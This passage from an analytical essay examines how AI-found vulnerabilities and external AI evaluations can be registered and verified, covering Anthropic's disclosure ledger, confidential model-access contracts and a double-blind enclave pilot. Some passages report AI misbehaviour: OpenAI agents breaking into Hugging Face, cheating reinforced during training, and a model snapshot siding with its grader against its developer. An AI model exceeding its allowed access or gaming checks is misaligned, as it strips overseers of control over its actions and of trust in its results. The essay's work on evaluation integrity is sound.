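- a description, technical details and steps for reproducing the problem
- severity ratings from Claude and from the outside firm that reviewed the finding
- the SHA-256 hash of a file demonstrating the flaw

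Anthropic writes these fields in a fixed order with no spaces between them, so that anyone can reproduce the same bytes, and marks unknown fields as null. It then hashes the document with SHA3-512 (which it writes as SHA-3-512), which is newer than SHA-256 and produces output twice as long.

Before Anthropic contacts the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a commitment date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date. After the disclosure window closes, it adds the identifier, the project and the type of flaw, and links to a page with the original document, which readers can check against the hash.

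The hashed document includes the severity ratings given at the time. If the outside firm later revises a rating, the page shows the new one beside the old one. This is better than most registrations, because readers can see the revision without searching for it.

Anthropic never removes a hash. If it retracts a finding, it marks the entry as withdrawn but keeps the hash and the date. If two entries turn out to describe the same flaw, it marks one as withdrawn in the same way and discloses the flaw under the other. A withdrawn entry normally keeps its full page if Anthropic has already published the finding, but sometimes Anthropic withdraws the publication itself and also removes the report and the original document.

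As of 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the findings, about one in eight. Three of its totals were lower than in October because it had found many duplicate reports and stopped counting them.

Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 straight to maintainers without an outside firm's review, and it warns that these may include false positives. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

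### Dates, salts and edits

The commitment date is the ledger's weakest part. Anthropic acknowledges that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash.

Suppose another researcher publishes a flaw on 15 October. On 2 November, a new entry appears in the ledger with a commitment date of 10 October, and it is later found to describe the same flaw. The ledger would look the same whether Anthropic computed the hash on 10 October, before the researcher published, or computed it on 20 October but gave it the date of an older internal record.

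Disputes over who discovered a vulnerability are likely as more people search the same code. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* mentions an OpenSSL flaw that another group, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has claimed someone else's discovery.

Anthropic could fix this with little effort by combining all its hashes in a Merkle tree at each update and having a timestamp authority date the root. One token would then cover all 7,349 entries. Until then, a copy of the page saved by someone else is better evidence than the date column, because it shows that a hash was public when they saved it.

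Anthropic's list of fields includes no salt. An outsider could not guess a whole page of technical description, but if Anthropic edits one field of a finding and later publishes the new version, a reader could try plausible changes to that field until one matched the old hash. Adding a salt would prevent this and take almost no effort.

Edits cause a bigger problem for readers. When Anthropic changes a document, it creates a new entry and marks the old one as withdrawn. If it does this before publication, the old entry shows only its hash and date, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic corrected a typo, lowered the severity from critical to medium, or decided that the flaw didn't exist.

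This makes it possible to commit to several versions of a finding and reveal only the most convenient one. The extra entries would remain visible as withdrawn, and an unusually large number of them would look suspicious, which is some protection. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by linking each new entry to the one it replaces and publishing both documents when the disclosure window closes.

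The ledger also depends on Anthropic opening its entries on time. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity found ten undisclosed findings that were already past the 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month. He called this the real test of the ledger. In November, Anthropic admitted that some high and critical findings were past 90 days and still unpublished, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. A delay can be justified when a fix is close, but readers could tell an extension from a missed deadline if Anthropic published a reason beside each overdue entry.

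### What the ledger answers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws. Critics objected that outsiders couldn't check the claim and that the severity ratings rested on 198 manual reviews. Garrity noticed that the announcement named only one flaw by its CVE number, its identifier in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. That flaw was missing from the ledger when the ledger launched.

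The later ledger resolves part of this. It lists the missing flaw, CVE-2026-4747, and Anthropic counts 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub security advisories across its findings. Anyone can look up the public records and advisories and read what the maintainers concluded. Garrity had also found fixes dated earlier than Anthropic's reports. Anthropic now counts a flaw as fixed only if the fix came after its report, although a later fix could still have resulted from someone else's report.

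The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports a much larger check of severity ratings, in which reviewers examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. If the 62.4% holds for all 6,202 findings with those ratings, about 3,900 are high or critical. "Thousands" therefore looks right, but the model's own count would be about 60% too high.

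The reviewers were mostly firms Anthropic had engaged, along with some of its own staff. Garrity's complaint that Anthropic publishes ratings without the measurements behind them still applies to the fields it lists. A reader can see that Claude rated a flaw critical and the firm rated it medium, but not whether they disagreed about the damage it could do or about how easily an attacker could reach it.

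The largest claims are not in the ledger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program that gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the program. Anthropic relaxed this rule in May, so they can now publish (Quartz, 2026), but they have no shared ledger that would let anyone check the total.

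### A list of flaws is not a study

Even a perfect ledger would show only that somebody knew about a flaw by a certain date, not how hard they had looked. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects in the program's first weeks, but a project in which Claude found nothing has no entry in the ledger.

Two models could each find 50 flaws, one by searching 100 projects at a cost of $10,000 and the other by searching 2,000 projects at a cost of $1 million. Their ledgers would look the same, although the first model is far better at finding flaws. The ledgers also wouldn't show whether the company had tried ten other models and dropped them.

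Registering a finding therefore requires a date that shows who knew of it first and a description that nobody can improve later. But to register a study, which makes a claim about a rate or a comparison, researchers have to specify the search before they begin it. Hashing every flaw on the day they discover it isn't a substitute, because they can still choose afterwards which searches to report.

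Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview is probably the better model, but the two totals don't show how much of the gap is due to the model, because the browser versions differed and the amount of searching may have differed too.

Anthropic's test on existing fixes is more informative because Anthropic reported what the model attempted, which lets readers calculate a success rate. Mythos Preview produced 8 exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and demonstrated 18 of 21 Windows flaws. It then produced 8 complete Windows exploits for about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Readers would still need a registration to know that the researchers chose the 18 fixes and 21 flaws before seeing how the model did on them.

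### Registering a search for flaws

Suppose a security team wants to test whether a new model finds serious flaws in more projects than its predecessor does. The team can publish most of its plan on the first day and keep only the project names secret.

| Field | What the team registers | Public on the first day? |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 40 projects that a custodian draws at random from 400, with the exact version of each | Only the number and the method |
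| Budget | $500 per project for each model | Yes |
| Stopping rule | A search ends when the money runs out, whatever the model has found | Yes |
| Severity scale | One named version of a public scale, applied by two reviewers who don't know which model found the flaw | Yes |
| Counting rule | A flaw counts once, and only if it was not already public | Yes |
| Main comparison | The number of projects in which each model finds a high or critical flaw | Yes |

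The stopping rule covers the whole study as well as each search. Suppose the models are equally good and the team keeps adding projects until the new model leads by five. Whenever only one model finds a serious flaw in a project, the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability. The lead is certain to reach five eventually, so a team with enough money could always declare the new model the winner. Fixing the number of projects at 40 prevents this.

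The severity scale needs as much care, because the ledger's figures show that ratings depend heavily on who does the rating. A team with ratings from the model, an outside firm and the maintainer could report whichever gave the result it wanted, just as the earlier team could choose among three rules for refusals. Maintainers' ratings may also arrive months later, or not at all, so the team has to register which ratings count and how it will handle missing ones.

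The team can publish the totals as soon as the reviewers have finished. It should release each finding when that project's disclosure window closes, and the list of targets only after the last window has closed. Naming 40 projects and saying that 12 of them contain serious flaws would help attackers choose targets. If one flaw takes a year to fix, the team can use a Merkle tree to reveal the other 39 projects and keep that one sealed.

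It should also hash each finding when a model discovers it and post the hash in a public ledger. Readers could then check at the end that every flaw in the total has an entry and that every project in the sample has a result, even if neither model found a flaw in it.

### When the flaw is in an AI model

These arrangements assume that somebody can fix the flaw and say when it is fixed. A programmer can usually correct a few lines of faulty code, but a language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and its developer may only be able to make a harmful response less common by retraining the model or adding a filter. If a prompt that used to work six times in ten now works once in fifty, the developer may call the flaw fixed even though an attacker can still succeed by trying more times.

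Project Zero has also sometimes gone back and forth several times with a vendor of ordinary software before they agreed on whether a flaw was fixed. Under its new policy, it avoids the argument by publishing on a set date regardless. Someone who reports a flaw in a model could do the same, publishing the remaining failure rate on a set date instead of a verdict on whether the flaw is fixed.

A set date is riskier, though, when the same flaw affects several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find such a flaw to report it to each company separately. If the companies work to different deadlines, the first to publish can expose the others' users, so the person reporting the flaw should give every company the same publication date.

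Companies could also warn each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that model developers need a process for sharing significant risks and the measures that reduce them. However, Project Zero discourages vendors from passing its reports to third parties because it has seen this lead to leaks and slower fixes. Sharing is still often hard to avoid when a flaw affects several manufacturers, as Spectre and Meltdown did. Project Zero held back the details of these processor flaws for 216 days.

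Disclosure is harder still for models that anyone can download. The developer can't update copies that people already have, so those copies stay vulnerable however long the disclosure window is. Researchers can publish which models are affected and how often the flaw appears, and leave the prompts that trigger it with a custodian.

Registration can help show whether a fix works. Suppose a researcher has 200 prompts that trigger a flaw. The researcher sends a random 100 to the developer, keeps the other 100 secret, and publishes a hash of the secret set with a registered pass mark. After the fix, the researcher runs both sets. If the failure rate has dropped from 60% to 2% on the prompts the developer saw, but only to 45% on the others, the developer has mostly blocked the examples in the report.

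## Testing under confidential model access

Anyone can test a released model by paying for access or downloading it, but outsiders can test an unreleased one only if its developer lets them. The developer typically asks them to sign a model-access agreement, a contract covering what they may do with the model and what they may publish afterwards.

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 1 March 2027 and offers the invented team access from 1 to 12 February. The developer wants to keep the model secret from competitors, and the team wants to keep its 200 tasks from the developer, which could train the model on them before the launch. The developer would also prefer that no report come out on launch day saying its model plants errors in code. The team wants readers to believe that it chose its analysis before it saw the results.

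### What each side has to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this conflict with four sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. They have a mutual privacy problem if each side needs something that the other wants to hide:

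P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Evaluators need access and information that developers want to keep confidential. They need a version of the model without safeguards to measure the most harm it could do, but that version could hurt people and embarrass the developer if it leaked. They need to know what the training data contained to tell whether the model is reasoning or recalling answers. They also need to know exactly which version they are testing. A developer has a reason to be vague about this, because it could then give evaluators a cautious version and sell customers a more useful one.

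The developer wants assurance that the evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and keeping the model secure. The easiest way to get it is to watch what they do on its servers, but this also shows the developer their test questions, which it has no legitimate use for.

Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether developers extended this promise to outside evaluators, or whether anyone could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions, not the fully private one.

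The evaluators' method can be as sensitive as their questions. Volkswagen installed software that recognized the official US emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout. If the developer in our example learned that the team counts refusals as harmless, it could lower the model's error rate by making it refuse more tasks.

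Keeping the evaluators' methods from the developer can also make a test less effective. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can get much of the same benefit by giving evaluators more access and information. A team that still wants the developer's advice should register first, then record each change the developer suggests.

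### Who can delay or edit the report

Readers seldom know what a developer can do to a report before publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Evaluators have little power to demand better terms because most of this testing is voluntary and the developer can refuse it.

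This is slowly changing. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for this work, has proposed a baseline, AEF-1, under which evaluators would disclose who they are, what they examined, and any limits on their access or on what they may publish.

The scope of a test can matter as much as the right to edit the report. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published a review of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the three reviewers had agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to exclude the question of how the behavior arose during training. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's own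 account, published the same day as the review, reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run and that training had then reinforced it. The agreement kept the reviewers from examining this claim, one of the most important about the incident. The exclusion is public, so readers at least know about the gap.

A developer needs some chance to respond, because evaluators make mistakes and a draft can accidentally reveal a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues propose fixed points at which companies can correct factual errors, add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

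A registration makes redactions requested by the developer easier to spot. Suppose the developer says that the result for prompt setting four would reveal an unannounced feature. If the team has registered all eleven settings, it can print ten results and a row marked "withheld at the developer's request". Readers can then assume the worst result for setting four and check whether the conclusion still holds. Without a registration, the team could print ten results and nobody would notice that one was missing.

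### Who should hold the registration

Readers have to trust the team about the registration's date and wording if only the team keeps it. A developer that holds the only copy can study the plan before the test and refuse to release it afterwards.

If each side has a copy of the plan, neither can change it without the other knowing, but they could still change it together. Both may have a reason to, since the developer wants a good result and the testing team wants access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may feel they need to please a company to get more work or keep their access, even if their fee doesn't depend on the result. If a hash of the plan is published, readers can detect any change once the plan is released, but the hash doesn't force either side to release the plan.

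Someone else therefore has to hold the record. The main options are a public registry that allows embargoes, a government institute, or an escrow agent, which is a neutral party that holds a document and releases it under agreed conditions.

| Holder | Who can suppress the record | What outsiders see if the report never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry under embargo | The team, if the registry lets it withdraw an embargoed plan | Nothing until the embargo ends, then the whole plan |
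| Escrow agent | Anyone whose consent the contract requires for release | Nothing until the release date, unless the contract requires an earlier announcement |
| Government institute | The institute, or the government it answers to | Whatever the institute chooses to publish |

A registry gives the developer the least power, as long as none of the developer's staff is an administrator who could object to the entry. But OSF publishes the plan automatically on the chosen date. If the plan names the model or describes how the team got access to it, and the developer still considers those details confidential, their release can put the team in breach of contract. The team should get the developer's written consent to the release date before the test, when neither of them knows the results.

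If an escrow agent holds the plan, the contract should require the agent to release it on a set date unless both the developer and the testing team approve a delay. If the release itself needed both parties' approval, the developer could block it by doing nothing. The agent should also publish the plan's hash and release date on the day it receives the plan, so that outsiders know the plan exists and when to expect it.

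A government institute is the best holder for plans that contain dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons. Some institutes already handle secret tests. For example, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates models on blind datasets. But a government may want to avoid embarrassing a company that it relies on or regards as a national asset. If the institute also runs the test, it holds its own registration, and readers again have to trust the evaluator.

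These options work best in combination. In a public registry, the team can post a short plan that gives the number of tasks, the main comparison and the rule for refusals, but omits the model's name and the prompts. The same entry can include a hash of the full plan, while an escrow agent or institute holds the plan itself. This fits the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which, in UK AISI's summary, recommends that evaluators be open about their purpose and methodology but withhold hazardous datasets and details of how to bypass a model's safeguards.

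### Four terms to put in the contract

An independent holder can't help if the contract lets the developer start early, swap models or end the test quietly. The agreement should therefore include at least these terms:

1. The developer opens access only after it receives proof of the registration.
2. The developer keeps a log of every model version that the team tests and gives a copy to the holder.
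3. The plan and the report have a release date that the developer can't move alone.
4. The holder publishes a notice if testing stops early.

The first term stops people with early access from searching for a result and then registering it. "Access" should cover demonstrations and earlier versions of the model as well as the final one. The developer can then use its server records to confirm that the team sent nothing before the registration date. Once access opens, the team can still run pilots on separate tasks, then file a second registration before the final run.

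The second term matters because an unreleased model may change during the test. MINT Research describes an experiment by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI. Apollo took snapshots from one OpenAI training run and gave them some extra training. In one scenario that tempted the model to break a promise, a late snapshot sided with the system that grades its answers, against the developer's preferences, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier snapshot. If a developer changed the model halfway through the invented team's test, the two groups of programs might differ for reasons unrelated to the replacement message.

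The log doesn't have to reveal anything about the models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary ID, which would still let evaluators check whether two tests used the same one and whether customers later received it. The developer could assign the wrong ID, but technology may eventually prevent this. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods.

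The contract should set the release date at 30 days after launch or a fixed date, such as 1 June 2027, whichever comes first. If it says only "30 days after launch", the developer can postpone publication by postponing the launch, and if the model never launches, the report is never published. The developer may have a good reason for an extension, such as an unfixed flaw, but the team or an arbitrator should have to agree, and the holder should announce the new date.

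The fourth term protects readers from seeing only the tests that went well. Suppose developers commission 20 tests and half of them go badly. If nine of the ten good results become public but only three of the ten bad ones do, three quarters of the published reports are favorable. Readers who knew that 20 tests had begun could work out that, with eight results unpublished, between 3 and 11 tests went badly. That range is wide but includes the true number, and knowing it would make readers much less confident in the nine good reports.

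The holder should state in the notice how much of the registered test the team had finished, but not why the test stopped. A developer may end a test because a server failed or because the early results looked terrible, and it can always claim that a server failed. If the holder uses the same wording every time, posting the notice doesn't accuse anyone, so the developer has less reason to resist it when negotiating the contract.

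Legislation will make some missing reports easier to notice. According to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. But these audits check whether a company complies with the law, so a developer could still abandon an ordinary test before release without telling anyone.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

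A contract can forbid the developer from reading the team's tasks, but the team can't easily check that the developer complies. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a technical alternative. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

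The pilot consisted of two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, ran the first with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which maintains the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both used PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined that lets organizations compute with data without sharing it.

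The two sides used a secure enclave, where the processor encrypts everything in memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The company that owns the computer can't read the data, even if it physically inspects the memory. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed hash of the software running in the enclave.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure in seven steps:

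1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code. They agree to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
3. Both ask the enclave for an attestation of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practice on.
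5. Each uploads its real material and code, hiding any passages that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose.

It is hard to approve code that one can't fully read, because the hidden passages could copy the prompts and send them to Google. The procedure therefore lets hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A program checks that the hidden passages obey this rule. The evaluator can then know, without learning how the model works, that the code won't leak the prompts.

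This improves on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that trial used only public material. The model was GPT-2, then five years old, and the benchmark was a five-row sample of biology questions. Bucknall and colleagues had also criticized the trial for letting the evaluator see the model's architecture.

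The new pilot didn't fully follow its own design. Google couldn't rewrite the model's code to use only open-source components without an enormous engineering effort, so the evaluators could neither inspect all of it nor check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm the hash, because the build needs private keys.

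Most importantly, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer conspire. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, which wasn't supposed to see the prompts. The evaluators had much better protection than a promise alone would have given them, but they still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests.

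The technical report gives no safety score for Gemini. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements, and nobody published a score. Trask and colleagues say the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, but they take this figure from NVIDIA's earlier measurements. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

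The pilot is therefore evidence that two organizations can run such a test, not that Gemini is safe. It also tested a model that Google had already made generally available in July 2025. A developer might be more nervous about uploading the weights of an unreleased model, and the largest models wouldn't fit on the single processor that the pilot used.

### Why attestation is not registration

An attestation shows which software an enclave ran, but not when the evaluators chose that software, what else they tried, or what they did with the output.

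Suppose the invented team runs its eleven prompt settings in an enclave on 3 February and receives a valid signed attestation for each. If it reports only the setting that produced a significant difference, the chance of a false positive will still be about 43%, the same as on an ordinary computer.

Much of an analysis can happen outside the enclave. In AVERI's evaluation, staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them themselves, so the attestation couldn't show whether they had settled the grading rules beforehand or how they treated borderline answers. The technical report refers to version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and to the hazard definitions of version 1.4 in another. Both may be correct, but a registration would have stated which version of each the graders planned to use.

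The invented team could join the two methods as follows:

1. It uses a mock model to write and debug its evaluation code, before it has any access to the real one.
2. It registers the hashes of the tasks, the evaluation code, the grading rules and the statistical analysis, along with the number of runs.
3. The enclave compares the uploaded files with the registered hashes and refuses to run if any of them differ.
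4. The attestation includes the registration's ID, the model's hash and the number of the run.
5. The enclave sends the full results to the team and a hash of them to the holder of the registration.

The team can use the mock model to find most formatting faults before registering. As long as the mock model's answers are made up, the team learns nothing from them about how the real model behaves.

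The number of runs needs to be recorded outside the enclave. An enclave destroys its memory key when it stops, so a team could run the test, shut the enclave down and start again at run one. The software could therefore add an entry to a public append-only log each time it starts, before it loads the tasks. If somebody switches the enclave off before the test finishes, the log will show a start without a result, and the holder can publish a notice.

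If people have to grade the answers, the enclave can shuffle them and remove any sign of which prompt produced each one. The graders return their marks to the enclave, which then runs the registered analysis. The team could still test the model on another computer first, so the developer has to withhold access until the team has registered.

### What the guidance recommends

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's claims and practices, based on deep access to confidential information. In its passage on reproducibility, Brundage and colleagues briefly support registering evaluation protocols, which they say can protect audits against bias. Auditors would specify the questions, metrics and success criteria before they know the results.

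The paper claims that registration ensures that conclusions "reflect genuinely confirmatory tests rather than post hoc rationalizations". That is too strong, because a registration can't show what the auditors had already seen or whether they filed rival plans. Registration is not among the paper's eight formal recommendations. The paper's 48 authors include staff from METR and Apollo Research, but it notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

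The same paper recommends that auditors be free to change the scope of their work when they discover something unexpected. This is sensible, since an auditor shouldn't ignore a serious problem because it falls outside the plan. The auditor can date the change, report the new finding as exploratory, and still complete the registered tests. The contract should guarantee enough time for both. Otherwise a company could argue that the new investigation has used up the time meant for the registered tests.

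Singapore's AI Safety Institute published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026 on behalf of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The paper also calls registration best practice, but only in its list of terms. Under its definition, evaluators document, review and approve both their experiments and "draft reports of results" before they begin setting up the model for testing, which is unusually early. A draft report written at that stage would have empty tables, so anyone could later see which results were missing.

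The definition doesn't specify who should approve the plan, where evaluators should store it or whether anyone else should see it. An institute could satisfy it by keeping a file on its own server. The document mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, which is what the invented team wants to measure.

Its advice on splitting a test set is still useful to that team. It suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% to refine the prompts and settings, and the other 20–30% for the final run. Evaluators shouldn't look at the final-run items until they have finished making adjustments. With 200 tasks, this would leave only 40 to 60 for the registered comparison. For a score near 50%, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks, compared with 3.5 for all 200.

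According to the document, these percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of items used for refinement usually matters more than the share. The team could therefore refine its prompts on 40 tasks and save 160, which would give a standard error of about 4 points. It could also do most of this refinement on the developer's previous model before 1 February. The prompts may suit the new model less well, but the team would have more of its twelve days for the registered run.
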